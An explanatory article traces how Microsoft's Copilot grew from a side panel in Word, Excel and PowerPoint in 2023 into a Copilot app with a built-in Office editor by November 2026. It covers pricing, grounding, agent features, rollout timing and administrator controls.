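# Office in Copilot: how Microsoft moved Word, Excel and PowerPoint inside its AI assistant

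## What was Copilot when it arrived inside Office in 2023?

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant for work that Microsoft launched in 2023 inside its Office apps, including Word, Excel and PowerPoint. On 17 November 2026, Microsoft announced the general availability of Office in Copilot, a feature for creating and editing documents, spreadsheets and presentations within the Copilot app (Spataro, 2026, *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*). Copilot also still runs inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

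Microsoft sells the Office apps to organisations through Microsoft 365, a subscription that also includes email (Outlook), meetings and chat (Teams), online storage (OneDrive and SharePoint) and tools for IT departments to manage accounts and security. Customers pay a fixed charge for each person who has the product, and each per-user licence is known in the industry as a seat.

Four of these subscriptions matter for Copilot's early history. Business Standard and Business Premium are for smaller firms and allow up to 300 users, as Practical 365's *Office 365 E3 and E5 Tenants Can Now Use Copilot* explains. Larger organisations buy Microsoft 365 E3 or the more expensive E5. E3 cost $36 per user per month in mid-2023, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Announces Microsoft 365 Copilot Pricing and Bing Chat Enterprise* (2023).

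### From announcement to sale

Microsoft (2023) announced Copilot on 16 March 2023, in two forms. One worked within Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams. The other, Business Chat, was a chat that drew on a person's calendar, emails, documents and meetings rather than working in a single file. A manager could ask it to tell the team how the product strategy had changed, and it would write a status update from that morning's meetings and messages.

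Copilot was still in early testing. In a longer post the same day, Microsoft said it was testing the product with 20 customers, eight of them Fortune 500 companies, but gave no price or release date. The productivity figures in both posts came from a different product, GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers. Of the developers who used it, 88 per cent said they were more productive. These self-reports about writing code gave buyers very little evidence of whether Copilot would help with memos and budgets.

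In May, Microsoft (2023) opened a paid, invitation-only preview to a first wave of 600 customers. On 18 July, Mehdi and Spataro (2023) announced in *Furthering our AI ambitions* that everyone else would pay $30 per user per month if they were on E3, E5, Business Standard or Business Premium. This was on top of what most business customers already paid, Bass (2023) reported for Bloomberg in *Microsoft will charge you $30 per month to use A.I. tools*. The monthly bill for an E3 user would rise 83 per cent, from $36 to $66.

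The same July post by Mehdi and Spataro introduced Bing Chat Enterprise, a chat assistant that answered from the web and came with all four subscriptions at no additional cost. The extra $30 for Copilot bought access to the company's own data and an assistant that worked inside the apps.

In September, Microsoft (2023) set the release date for 1 November and changed the name of Business Chat to Microsoft 365 Chat. The product itself was called Copilot for Microsoft 365 for a while. Availability at launch was narrower than the July list had suggested. According to TJ_Devine (2023), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot is generally available*, only enterprise customers could buy Copilot, and they had to call their Microsoft account representative. Customers also needed E3 or E5 and at least 300 seats, and there was no trial, according to larabems (2023), a Microsoft employee, in *Microsoft 365 Copilot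 is generally available now!*. The price required an annual commitment (Redmondmag, 2023).

Under those terms, the smallest possible purchase was 300 seats for twelve months, which cost $108,000. Small firms had to wait until January 2024, when Microsoft dropped the minimum and opened sales to Business Standard and Business Premium customers. It announced the changes in *Bringing the full power of Copilot to more people and businesses*.

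### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee wants a two-page project proposal based on an existing report and a spreadsheet, a request close to one of Microsoft's launch examples.

The employee first opens Word, where a box titled "Draft with Copilot" appears on a blank page. In a document that already has text, the employee can instead click the Copilot icon to open a chat panel at the side. The employee types a request into the box in ordinary language and adds the files to use. Microsoft's *Compose and summarize documents with Copilot in Word* gave the limit as three files in the spring of 2024. By early 2025 the limit was ten items, which could include emails and meetings, according to Microsoft's *Draft and add content with Copilot in Word*.

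Microsoft calls the next step grounding. Its *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* defines this as connecting the answer to real information. Copilot runs on a large language model, which MIT Sloan defines as a neural network that predicts sequences of words. The model learns from a huge body of general text that doesn't cover this company's project, so software takes text from the chosen files and adds it to the employee's request before sending it to the model.

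Training a separate model on each customer's files would have been expensive and might not have respected permissions, according to Practical 365's *Deep Dive into Copilot for Microsoft 365*, an independent account by a consultant who had used the preview for months. Permissions mattered because a company's storage holds salary lists and merger plans as well as project reports. Copilot could draw only on data that the individual user already had permission to view, according to Microsoft's privacy documentation. But if a firm had left the salary list open to all staff, Copilot could use it in an answer to any of them.

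Microsoft's launch posts gave the impression that Copilot would find relevant material by itself. It did so in the chat, but Practical 365 found that it ran no search inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint, so the user had to point to each file. If an employee forgot that last year's proposal existed, the draft would leave it out.

The enlarged request then goes to the model, which in 2023 was OpenAI's GPT-4 running in Microsoft's data centres. The model keeps no memory between calls, so every call has to include the whole conversation so far, the file text and a set of hidden instructions. The model writes prose directly. For actions such as building slides or adding a PivotTable, Microsoft used a more indirect method, according to Practical 365. The hidden instructions included a small set of permitted commands, called the Office Domain Specific Language. The model wrote its answer in those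 commands, and ordinary software checked them and translated them into operations that the app could carry out. This check could catch a malformed command before it changed the document.

Before showing the employee a response, the system also runs it through safety, security and privacy checks and sometimes fetches more company data, according to Microsoft's training material.

The draft then appears in Word with a small bar of options. The employee can keep it, discard it, ask for a fresh version or type a change such as "make it more concise". Each change produces a new draft, and the employee can use arrows to return to earlier ones. Pressing "Keep it", or clicking into the page and typing, turns the draft into normal text and removes the option to regenerate it.

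### What it could do in each app

The design fitted Word best. Besides drafting, Copilot could summarise a long document, answer questions about it, offer several rewrites of a paragraph, change the tone from casual to professional and turn text into a table.

In PowerPoint, Copilot could turn a Word document into slides with speaker notes, or start from a short prompt or an outline. It could also condense a long presentation and rearrange a slide, for example by turning three bullet points into three columns, each with a picture.

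Copilot was most limited in Excel. Microsoft's March demonstration was mostly about analysis. A user could ask for sales by type and channel, or for the effect of a different growth rate on gross margin, and Copilot would build a model without altering the data. By September, Microsoft's list of features also included adding formula columns, sorting, filtering and colouring cells that met a condition. But at release Copilot in Excel worked only in English, while the rest of the product supported eight languages. Half a year later it still carried a "Preview" label, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Excel*. The data had to be in Excel's formal table format, which many working spreadsheets don't use, and a response on a large table could take 30 seconds or more.

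Some limits applied more widely:

- Copilot needed files in Microsoft's cloud. Practical 365 found that it would not work in a Word or PowerPoint document on the user's own PC, and network traffic suggested why: Copilot seemed to read the cloud copy, even when the document was open on the screen.
- Each app worked alone. A user in Excel could not ask Copilot to turn a table into a Word document. PowerPoint could build slides from a Word file, but the user had to start in PowerPoint.
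- It could be wrong. Language models sometimes produce false statements in confident prose, which the field calls hallucinations. Grounding makes them less likely without removing them, and Microsoft told Excel users to review and verify everything Copilot made.

Microsoft sold Copilot as a way to save time, but checking its output uses up some of that time. A paragraph of prose is quick to check against a source, but a column of formulas can take as long to check as to write, especially for the less experienced users whom Microsoft hoped to turn into data analysts. The launch material included no measurement of the time saved after checking.

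### Who did the work, and how customers paid

In this design, people began document work by opening a file in the relevant app, such as Word for a document or PowerPoint for slides, and Copilot's abilities depended on which app they were using. Microsoft 365 Chat was a partial exception from the start. It could search across everything and write a plan or an update, and by September 2023 Microsoft was already promoting it as the product's main attraction. But the controls for drafting, formatting and calculating were in the apps.

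The person also did most of the editing. Copilot could write a whole first draft and make particular changes on request, but someone had to read each result and decide what to ask for next. Microsoft presented this as a benefit. In its March announcement it told users that they would always be in control, and in its privacy documentation it described drafts for people to review "rather than fully automating these tasks". A long chain of unsupervised edits would also have been unlikely to work well, because the model made mistakes and the assistant was confined to one app.

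Copilot was an optional extra at a flat $30 per user per month, regardless of how much the employee used it. Customers knew the year's cost in advance, but wasted $360 a year on every idle seat. For Microsoft, each request consumed computing time, and Practical 365 thought it likely that a single question in the chat often set off several calls to GPT-4. Heavy users therefore cost Microsoft more to serve than light users, for the same fee. That was tolerable while a typical request was one summary or one draft, but it becomes harder to sustain once a single instruction can set off many steps of work.

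## How did Copilot move from a side panel to an app of its own?

Between 2024 and 2026 Microsoft kept improving the Copilot assistant inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint while also building up a separate Copilot app. In the app, people could start a document by describing what they wanted, but until late 2026 they still had to open Word, Excel or PowerPoint for detailed editing.

### A page outside Word, and a new name for the Office app

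On 16 September 2024, Microsoft gave Copilot's chat its own place to write, called Copilot Pages. It gathered material from the web and a company's data on a page where the user could keep working on it with Copilot (Spataro, 2024, *Microsoft 365 Copilot enters wave 2 with new capabilities*). The same updates, called Wave 2, also added to Copilot inside the Office apps, with data analysis in Excel and storytelling in PowerPoint among the priorities.

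Pages used Loop, Microsoft's tool for shared notes, rather than Word. Office 365 IT Pros' independent article *Copilot Chat Arrives in Microsoft 365 Apps* (2025) says Microsoft meant people to keep working in Loop, but rates Word as the more sophisticated writing tool. A year after Pages appeared, moving an answer from Copilot to Word could still mean going through a page first, and Microsoft was only then preparing an "Open in Word" button.

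At the start of 2025, Microsoft renamed the Microsoft 365 (Office) app, where people found their files and opened the Office apps. It became the Microsoft 365 Copilot app and got a new icon, as Svensson (2025) told early testers that April in *What's new in the Microsoft 365 Copilot app*. The change applied on phones, in Windows and on the web, including at office.com, according to Microsoft's support page on the transition.

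After the renaming, people still edited their files in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. But those who went to office.com for their documents now arrived in an app named after the assistant, and Microsoft could add features to it without asking them to install or learn about another app.

### Chat for everyone inside Office

On 15 September 2025, Microsoft began rolling out Copilot Chat as a side pane in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and the note-taking app OneNote, at no extra cost to Microsoft 365 users. Paying Copilot customers had had an assistant beside their documents since 2023, and the rollout gave one to users without a Copilot licence. Microsoft withdrew it from some of those users in April 2026.

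The free pane answered from the web and the open file. To bring in another file, the user typed a slash and searched for its name. A paid licence let the chat draw on all the emails, meetings, chats and shared documents the user could see. Patton (2025), in *Copilot Chat comes to the Microsoft 365 apps*, presented the benefit as less copying and pasting, file uploading and switching between apps.

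In September 2025, Microsoft argued that having the conversation and the document in different windows was a problem. It brought the conversation to the document, which gave people a reason to stay in Word. Fourteen months later, it made nearly the same case for Office in Copilot, but this time it moved Word, Excel and PowerPoint into the assistant.

### Agent Mode and Office Agent

Two weeks later, on 29 September, Microsoft announced two features with similar names. Agent Mode worked on a file open in an Office app, while Office Agent worked in Copilot's chat and produced a new file. Microsoft's *Vibe working* (2025) introduced both under a label borrowed from "vibe coding", in which a programmer describes the software and an AI writes most of the code. Developers had already warned that vibe coding could introduce hard-to-catch errors, as The Decoder's *Microsoft adds autonomous AI agents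 to Copilot for Office apps* noted.

Both features depended on improvements in the underlying models. Copilot had software for turning a model's commands into edits from the start, but according to Microsoft's *Copilot’s agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available* (2026), the models of 2023 were not powerful enough to command the applications. Copilot could answer questions about a document but often failed when asked to edit it.

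Agent Mode took over part of the user's job of checking each result and deciding what to do next. In Excel it used OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before giving an answer. In one of Microsoft's examples, the user asks for a full analysis of a sales table, with visuals. The agent chooses the formulas, creates new sheets and builds charts. It then evaluates its work and fixes any problems, repeating both steps until the result passes its checks. For instance, if a growth formula returned an error because last year's column was blank, an agent of this kind could notice and rewrite the formula without being asked. At the end the user gets a summary of the findings and the checks, and can ask for changes.

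Small gains in reliability make a large difference to work with many steps. If a model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and nothing catches its mistakes, it will finish a 20-step job without an error only about 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, that rises to 82 per cent. Checking and repairing can improve the odds, but only if the model detects its own mistakes.

The early version of Agent Mode checked its own work but missed many errors. In Microsoft's evaluation, it scored 57.2 per cent on SpreadsheetBench, a collection of spreadsheet tasks, so more than two in five results were wrong. Microsoft wrote that the agent worked until the outcome was "verified", which meant that the result had passed the AI's own checks, and a user with an important budget still had to go through the formulas.

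In Word, Agent Mode drafted and restructured text, asked clarifying questions and applied Word's styles. One of Microsoft's sample requests was to update a table in a monthly report with figures from an email, then summarise what had changed since the previous month's report.

Office Agent started without a file. When a user asked for slides on trends in sports clothing, it first asked about length, audience and visual theme. It then researched the subject on the web while showing a live preview of the slides. Finally, it made the presentation by writing code that produced the file when run. It ran quality checks along the way. The user could ask for changes in the chat or finish the file in PowerPoint.

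At launch, the two features also ran on different companies' models, with Office Agent using Anthropic's. But by November, users of Agent Mode in Excel could choose between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The lasting difference was where the work happened. Agent Mode made Excel and Word more useful to work in, while Office Agent could produce a presentable set of slides before the user opened PowerPoint.

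Microsoft first released Agent Mode and Office Agent through Frontier, its early-access programme, so few people could use them. Agent Mode was open to customers with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence and to subscribers on the household plans (Personal, Family and Premium), but it ran only in the web versions of Excel and Word. Office Agent, which later mattered most for the move out of the Office apps, was available only in English and only to household subscribers in the United States, and business customers had to wait for their version.

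### Making files from a conversation

Microsoft (2025) announced the business version at its Ignite conference in November 2025. It consisted of separate Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents in Copilot's chat, again offered through the Frontier programme. Microsoft said customers could now start a document in either the chat or the apps. It also introduced Work IQ, a system that finds the emails, meetings and files relevant to a request and gives them to the model.

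An employee could open an agent from the app's navigation pane or by typing its name after an @ sign. The Word agent was for documents such as policies and technical papers. The Excel agent analysed data and wrote formulas, and the PowerPoint agent built slides from an outline or an existing document. All three could use company information and the web, and the employee could refine the result over several messages.

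In a notice of 18 November, Microsoft (2025) told IT administrators that the chat was suitable for broad changes, but that people would open the file in Word, Excel or PowerPoint for "more extensive or granular editing". An employee could thus ask the PowerPoint agent to shorten a presentation, but would open PowerPoint to move a single chart label.

Microsoft moved the start of the wider release from 29 January 2026 to 9 February and expected to finish by the end of that month. The agents appeared only for people with a Copilot licence whose organisation allowed the use of Anthropic's models. Most companies could therefore first make Office files from chat in early 2026, some months after the announcements.

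By this point the chat could create Office files, and the Office apps had an agent that could edit them in detail, but the Copilot app had no editor.

### Spring 2026: Cowork, and a new default in Office

On 9 March 2026 Microsoft announced another batch of updates, Wave 3, and explained how working in the apps was meant to fit with working in chat. People would use Copilot inside the apps when a document was already under way, and agents in chat when work began with a conversation. Microsoft's *Powering Frontier Transformation with Copilot and agents* (2026) treated the two as equally important.

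The main new feature was Cowork, which used the technology behind Anthropic's Claude Cowork. A user could give it a whole task instead of asking for a single document. It broke the task into steps, worked across several tools and files, and could run for minutes or hours while the user followed its progress, redirected it or stopped it. In 2023 each request had been confined to one Office app, but a Cowork task was not tied to any of them.

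In March, Cowork was a research preview for a small group of customers, and Microsoft planned to open it to the Frontier programme that same month. Microsoft later announced its full release in *Copilot Cowork is now generally available*.

With Wave 3, Microsoft also made a good argument for keeping work in the Office apps. It wrote that many AI tools tried to produce a document in a single attempt, missed context, ignored how the apps worked, and left people with several downloaded versions. Copilot made its edits inside the apps, where people could review and undo each change. Part of this criticism of other companies' products also applied to Copilot's own chat, where users could create a file but had to go elsewhere to revise it in detail.

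In the Wave 3 post, Microsoft also retired the name Agent Mode, having concluded that the feature was now how Copilot worked and that a separate mode made little sense. Work IQ now supplied context to these in-app edits too, whereas in 2023 Word users had to point Copilot to each file themselves.

On 22 April Microsoft declared agentic editing generally available in all three apps and made it the default for Microsoft 365 Copilot customers and Premium subscribers. Household customers on the Personal and Family plans could use it as well. Before this, someone who wanted Agent Mode in Excel had to find it in Copilot's Tools menu. Now an ordinary request in the Copilot pane could lead to several edits to the open file. The three apps had reached this point at different speeds:

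| App | Early access | General availability |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 29 September 2025, on the web | November 2025 |
| Excel | 29 September 2025, on the web; on Windows by 18 November, according to Microsoft's notice to administrators | By 9 March 2026 |
| PowerPoint | November 2025 | 22 April 2026 |

Microsoft credited the change to AI models, which it said had become better over the previous year at following instructions and at making a series of edits that still matched what the user wanted. It published figures showing that people used the feature more and liked it better, but these came from its own data over a single month.

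The April release made a separate Copilot app more practical, although on its own it looks like a move away from one, because it gave Word users a much stronger assistant inside Word than they had in 2023. When Copilot could only suggest text, users needed Word's controls close at hand to do the rest. Once it could do most of the formatting and restructuring on instruction, they could spend longer in a conversation before needing those controls.

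The Copilot app's design was changing in the same direction. On 28 May Microsoft (2026) announced a larger prompt box that showed tools suited to the task. It described the box, previously a static line for typing, as a workspace. The redesign also gave Copilot a single entry point across the Office apps, so Microsoft was still developing Copilot inside Office as well as in its own app.

### Two Copilot apps become one

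Until the summer of 2026, Microsoft had two main Copilot apps. Microsoft Copilot was a general chatbot for consumers. The Microsoft 365 Copilot app was the renamed Office hub, which people used with either work or personal accounts.

Microsoft began merging them before it showed the finished product. Account updates started on 18 August, according to Microsoft's support page on the change. Consumers kept their chats and most of their content when they moved to an updated app, which people on phones had to download afresh. Microsoft retired its AI-made podcasts and the consumer version of Deep Research, a tool for long reports, and turned group chats into one-to-one conversations. Employees with a work account saw little change beyond a new name and icon.

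People could sign in to the merged app with a work account, a personal account or both. Microsoft kept the data from the two accounts separate, so an employee's company files would not appear in answers to questions asked from a personal account.

As part of the merger, Microsoft moved the files that people had shared with or created in the standalone Copilot app to OneDrive, where many Office users already kept their work. But at this stage it still advertised the app as an easy way to get from a chat to Word or Excel.

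The unveiling followed on 25 September. Microsoft showed a single app with tabs, called simply Copilot, as Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Shows Off Its New Copilot 'Super App'*, reported. It had three new parts:

- Home brought together Chat, for questions and first drafts, and Cowork, for longer tasks.
- Code let people without a programming background build software, using the technology behind GitHub Copilot.
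- Autopilot was an agent with its own identity and memory that kept working in the background.

Office was part of Home. In *Microsoft Copilot Home, Code and Autopilot*, Quickenden (2026) quoted Microsoft's chief partner officer, Nicole Dezen, who described Home as the place where Chat and Cowork come together "with the full power of Office". That day, Hardawar (2026) reported the addition of Office in *Microsoft's Copilot app adds Office, natural coding and automation*, although Home had not yet been released. Four days later, Millward (2026) reported in *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* that Home was due "in the coming weeks" and would at first be available only through the Frontier programme.

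Microsoft explained the Office part on 9 October, in *Introducing Office in the new Microsoft Copilot app*. A user could start in Chat or Cowork and ask for, say, a launch brief based on research notes. Copilot would create a Word document and open it beside the conversation. The user could then ask Copilot for a more direct opening, or click into the document and edit the text themselves with the familiar Word controls. Colleagues could comment and edit at the same time.

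The Copilot app had lacked direct editing. In February 2026, a person who had made a document in chat went to Word for detailed changes. Now the editor was in the Copilot app, and the document was an ordinary Office file in OneDrive that the person could also open in Word. Everyone worked on the same file, which also addressed Microsoft's complaint in March that AI tools scattered copies of a document.

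According to the October post, Office was arriving in the app "today", but most customers probably waited until the following month. Microsoft's summary for October listed the new Home as reaching Frontier customers that month and everyone else in November. On 17 November, at Ignite, Microsoft announced the general availability of Home and Office in Copilot. Its summary of that month's changes (Microsoft, 2026) also dated the Office rollout to November.

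The rest of the new app was less complete. Spataro wrote in his Ignite post that Code was still some weeks from general availability and that Autopilot was only beginning to reach Frontier customers. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 features in that week's announcements. Of these, 76 were ready to use, and most of those were for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business. It judged Home and Office in Copilot to be the features that had really arrived for Microsoft 365 users.

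Microsoft kept developing Copilot inside the Office apps during the same weeks. In October it added accounting skills to Copilot in Excel and a legal plugin to Copilot in Word. It also redesigned the Copilot panes in Word, Excel and PowerPoint to match the look of the Copilot app, according to its summary for the month (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's release notes of 4 November, less than two weeks before the Ignite announcement, list further additions to Copilot in the desktop and web apps, including a way for Excel users to navigate the changes made to a workbook.

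## What is Office in Copilot, and how does it work?

Office in Copilot is an editor for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files that opens inside the Copilot app, next to the conversation. In May 2026, Microsoft had already made Office files in Copilot's answers open within the chat instead of in a new browser tab, but only for reading, according to Topedia Blog's *Word, Excel, and PowerPoint files now open inline in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat* (2026). Users still had to go to Office for the web, the browser version of the apps, to correct a mistake.

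Microsoft announced the editor's general availability on 17 November, but not every user got it that day. According to Microsoft's release notes, new Copilot features reach some of an organisation's users first and the rest later, so two colleagues may see different versions of the app for a while.

### One file, from request to finished document

Suppose an employee has to write a brief for a product launch, as in the example that Microsoft used in October.

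The employee starts in Home, which has a single box for requests. Microsoft's sample request was for an executive summary, key messages, risks and next steps. The employee can now type an ordinary request without calling up the Word agent first. Microsoft is retiring the separate Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents by the end of December 2026, according to Topedia Blog's *Retirement of the Word, Excel, and PowerPoint Agents in Copilot* (2026). Files made with the agents will stay as they are. Old conversations will remain readable, but nobody will be able to continue them, so someone halfway through a presentation will have to start a new conversation to get more changes from Copilot.

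If a draft of the brief already exists, the employee can open it from the app's Library. The Library holds recent Word, Excel and PowerPoint files made in either Copilot or the Office apps, along with Copilot's own pages and AI-generated images. Access to existing files matters because much office work consists of revising earlier documents, such as last quarter's report.

Work IQ then looks for material for Copilot to write from. Spataro argued in the Ignite post that giving a model access to a company's information isn't enough, because the hard part is working out what matters for the task. Across all customers, Microsoft 365 holds more than 19.5 exabytes of data, and 90 billion emails, 15 billion Teams messages and 10 billion files are added every week. One employee can see only a tiny part of that, but even one person's mailbox holds far more than a model needs for a two-page brief.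 Work IQ might pick out the notes from the last planning meeting and an email that moved the launch date, and leave out the rest.

The separate agents could also use files the user uploaded, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Word, Excel, and PowerPoint Agents*. Work IQ followed the 2023 permissions rule when it fetched company data for those agents, according to the summary of Microsoft's documentation in Collab365's *Microsoft adds file-creation agents to Copilot with admin controls*.

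Automatic selection saves time, but it makes a draft more likely to rely on incomplete or outdated information than when people chose the files themselves. If Work IQ finds the email with the original launch date but misses the one that changed it, the brief will contain the wrong date, and the sentence will still read well. Employees who didn't pick the sources themselves therefore have to check what the draft is based on.

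Copilot can use AI models from several companies, and Auto chooses one for each task. It also sets the effort, meaning roughly how much computing the model does before it answers. Auto balances quality, speed and cost. For example, it might send a request to shorten one paragraph to a small, fast model, and a risk analysis based on a dozen documents to a stronger model that takes longer.

The employee can also choose an OpenAI or Anthropic model manually, if the organisation's policies allow it. This may be sensible for a contract or a board paper, because Auto's choice depends partly on cost, and the person whose name is on the document may care much more about quality.

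If the request is complex, Auto may recommend moving it from Chat to Cowork. For example, a request for the brief, a set of slides and a budget from the same notes suits Cowork better because it involves several pieces of work. Copilot moves the request only if the employee agrees.

The finished draft opens as a Word document beside the conversation. The employee can then edit it by giving Copilot instructions or by typing in the document. An instruction works well for a change that needs new text or affects many places, such as Microsoft's example of adding a table that compares three rollout options. Typing is quicker when the employee knows exactly what is wrong, such as a price or a colleague's job title. The employee can still ask Copilot for more changes after editing by hand.

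The employee can share the file from within the app. Colleagues who join can see who else is in the document, and all changes appear as people make them.

The Copilot app and Word open the same file in OneDrive, so if the employee corrects the price in the Copilot app, the corrected price appears when they open the brief in Word. Formatting, comments, sharing permissions and version history also stay with the file, according to *Introducing Office in the new Microsoft Copilot app*. Version history is especially useful because Copilot can rewrite several pages at once, and the employee may want the old ones back.

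Microsoft also promised that people would not lose context when they switched to the separate apps. The document carries over because Copilot and the apps use the same file. It is less clear whether the employee could open Word and continue the same conversation in the Copilot pane there. That would matter to someone who had spent half an hour explaining to Copilot what the brief was for.

### Where people may still need the desktop apps

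In an October launch post, Microsoft promised full editing capabilities in the Copilot app. Word and Excel have gained an enormous number of functions since the 1980s, some of which only a few specialists use, so a finance department can't tell from that general promise whether its month-end workbook will run. It is still unclear whether the app supports several of the functions such departments depend on.

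The most obvious case is macros, which are small programs inside a file, most often an Excel workbook, that carry out a series of steps when someone presses a button. Many companies have workbooks that depend on macros written years ago in VBA, Microsoft's programming language for Office. Excel for the web has long been able to open these workbooks but not run their macros. The editor in the Copilot app probably uses the same technology as the web version, and if so, it will have the same limit.

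Add-ins pose a similar problem. These are tools that other companies make for the Office apps, such as a reference manager in Word or a market-data feed in Excel. A reference manager adds its own buttons to Word, and it is unclear whether those buttons appear when the document is open in the Copilot app. The app has a Plugins section for agents, connections to other data sources and reusable instructions called skills, but these extend what Copilot can do.

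Large workbooks face two limits, because the editor has to load and recalculate the file and Copilot has to analyse the data. A workbook could open without trouble and still be too big for Copilot to handle well, or the other way round. Copilot was slow with large tables in 2023, even in Excel itself. The models have improved a great deal since then, but a company with very large workbooks would need to test those files in the new editor.

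Copilot can't draft or edit anything without an internet connection because its AI models run in data centres. Desktop Word, by contrast, lets people keep typing offline. The Copilot app may also allow some manual editing offline, but it is poorly suited to this because it relies on online storage and an online assistant.

The timing of the launch drew attention to this dependence on Microsoft's services. *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a Microsoft 365 outage had taken down Outlook and Teams around the world a week earlier, and that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, opened the Ignite keynote by acknowledging that Microsoft had work to do. The outage isn't evidence about the Copilot app in particular, but it does give companies a reason to keep desktop apps that can open a file when an online service fails.

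On phones, by contrast, Microsoft had been moving editing out of the Copilot app. In 2025 it announced that the app for iPhone and iPad would send people to the separate Word, Excel and PowerPoint apps to edit their documents. Microsoft said it made the change because the separate apps had first-rate editing, their own Copilot features and fast performance. A notice from Microsoft (2025) that November covered the same change on Android, where the Copilot app also lost its offline files. People could open a document in the Copilot app and ask questions about it, but they couldn't edit it there.

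According to Microsoft's support page on these changes (2026), a Microsoft 365 subscriber creates a new file on a phone by asking for it in the Copilot app, which produces a download link that leads to Word, Excel or PowerPoint for editing. Someone without a subscription has to create the file in one of those apps from the start. The page is dated February 2026, but Microsoft has since added a note that Home is still rolling out and that the app may look different, so phones with the new Home might work differently.

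For now, Office in Copilot is best thought of as a feature for computers. That would fit its design, because showing a conversation and a spreadsheet side by side takes a wide screen. But two of the reasons Microsoft gave in 2025 for keeping editing in the separate apps, better editing and speed, could also apply to laptops. Users will have to judge whether the new editor has caught up on those points.

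### What administrators can control

A company's IT department needs to protect the documents that staff open in the new editor, and it may also want to stop some staff from using the editor at all. Microsoft's existing controls are much better at protecting documents than at restricting who can use the editor.

Files in the Copilot app keep the organisation's existing security labels and compliance rules. For example, a label might mark a budget as confidential and restrict who can open it. The Copilot app opens the same file as Excel, so the label still applies when an employee edits the budget beside a conversation.

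Administrators can also decide which companies' AI models their staff may use. According to Collab365, blocking Anthropic's models removed the separate agents for everyone with a Copilot licence. But Auto can choose among models from several companies, so if an administrator blocks Anthropic's models today, Copilot might still make documents with an OpenAI model.

Administrators can block the Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents in Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing AI agents, though they can't disable them completely because Microsoft manages them, according to Topedia Blog. That block will soon have no effect, because Microsoft is retiring the agents and making file creation an ordinary part of Copilot Chat. A company that blocked the Word agent to stop staff from generating reports in chat will need another way to do so. It is uncertain whether administrators can turn off Office in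 Copilot without also turning off Chat and Cowork.

Administrators could restrict the whole app instead. On phones, for example, they can control access to the Copilot app through Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service, and through their policies for company devices. But restricting the app to stop someone from editing a spreadsheet would also take away the rest of Copilot.

In early November, Microsoft gave administrators a new report on agent use. It counts active users with and without a Copilot licence, and shows whether the agents they use came from Microsoft, one of its partners, the organisation or an individual user. But the report covers agents, so it may miss documents that people create by asking Chat directly. Office Watch found that most of the new tools for governing agents that Microsoft announced at Ignite were still in preview, and advised IT departments to start testing them.

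### The rest of the Copilot app, and the Ignite count

Office in Copilot is one part of a larger app, and other parts were much less ready in November.

| Part | What it does | Status at Ignite, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Starting screen that combines Chat and Cowork | Generally available |
| Cowork | Carries out whole tasks, including on a schedule | Generally available, now within Home |
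| Code | Builds apps from descriptions in ordinary language | Frontier programme; general release due in December |
| Autopilot | Works in the background with its own account, mailbox and files | Starting to reach Frontier customers |
| Workspaces | Gives a team a shared place to work with Copilot and agents | Needs the Frontier programme, an extra licence or both |

The status of Workspaces is the least clear of these. Microsoft's October summary included Workspaces in the new layout of Home, which was due to reach customers worldwide in November. But on 18 November, Office Watch still listed Workspaces among the features that most people couldn't use yet. Both may be right, because a menu can list a feature before everyone can use it.

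Such confusion was common at Ignite, and Office Watch tried to measure it. Microsoft's Book of News for the conference contained 59 announcements this year. A single announcement often covered several features at different stages, perhaps one that was ready and three in preview. Office Watch split the announcements into 215 features, then sorted those by whether customers could use them.

Seventy-six features, or 35 per cent of the total, were generally available. Another 8 were live but cost extra, which brought the usable total to 84, or 39 per cent. More than half, 109 features, were in preview or limited to the Frontier programme. Eight of the remaining 22 had a release date.

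Counting features is more accurate than counting announcements, but it gives every feature equal weight, so a small addition to Azure counts as much as a new way of editing every Word document. Of the 76 available features, 51 belonged to Azure and other platforms used mainly by developers, which left 25 for everyone else. The 35 per cent figure is a fair measure of how much of what Microsoft had announced was finished, but it is a poor guide to how much had changed for someone who writes reports.

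Office Watch thought very little changed that week for most Microsoft 365 users. It pointed out that even Office in Copilot and Home were features Microsoft had already announced. It also warned that "generally available" doesn't mean available to everyone, because a customer may need a particular licence, which Microsoft rarely names.

### How far this is a reversal

Office in Copilot can fairly be called a reversal of the earlier layout and order of work. In 2023, the document filled the window and Copilot appeared in a side pane. In the Copilot app, the conversation comes first and the document opens next to it. People used to open Word and then ask for help, but they can now ask Copilot for help and get a Word document.

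But Microsoft has kept Word, Excel and PowerPoint as separate apps, and Copilot can make long series of edits inside each of them. In October, the same month it introduced Office in Copilot, Microsoft gave Copilot in Excel a skill for cleaning up data and improved how Copilot in PowerPoint handles a company's branding. This continued investment suggests that Microsoft doesn't plan to close the apps.

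The change also varied by device and licence. On phones, editing moved out of the Copilot app and into the Office apps. For people without a paid Copilot licence, the change was closer to a true reversal, though it came months earlier. From 15 April 2026 they lost Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote but kept it in the Copilot app and Outlook, according to a Microsoft notice that kurtsh (2026) reproduced. Employees in this group then had to leave Word to get Copilot's help with a Word document.

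Microsoft has given employees with a licence and a computer a second place to do the same work. They can start a budget in the Copilot app, finish it in Excel with the Copilot pane open, and go back to the app the next day. They can also ignore the new app and keep using Copilot in Excel.

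## Why did Microsoft put the apps inside Copilot?

Microsoft says it put the apps inside Copilot because office work is scattered across too many tools. On the day Office in Copilot became generally available, Spataro wrote that a job involves asking questions, handing over tasks, building things and following up until they are finished. Each of these used to need a different tool, he wrote, and employees had to connect the work themselves, so Microsoft "built one place for all of it".

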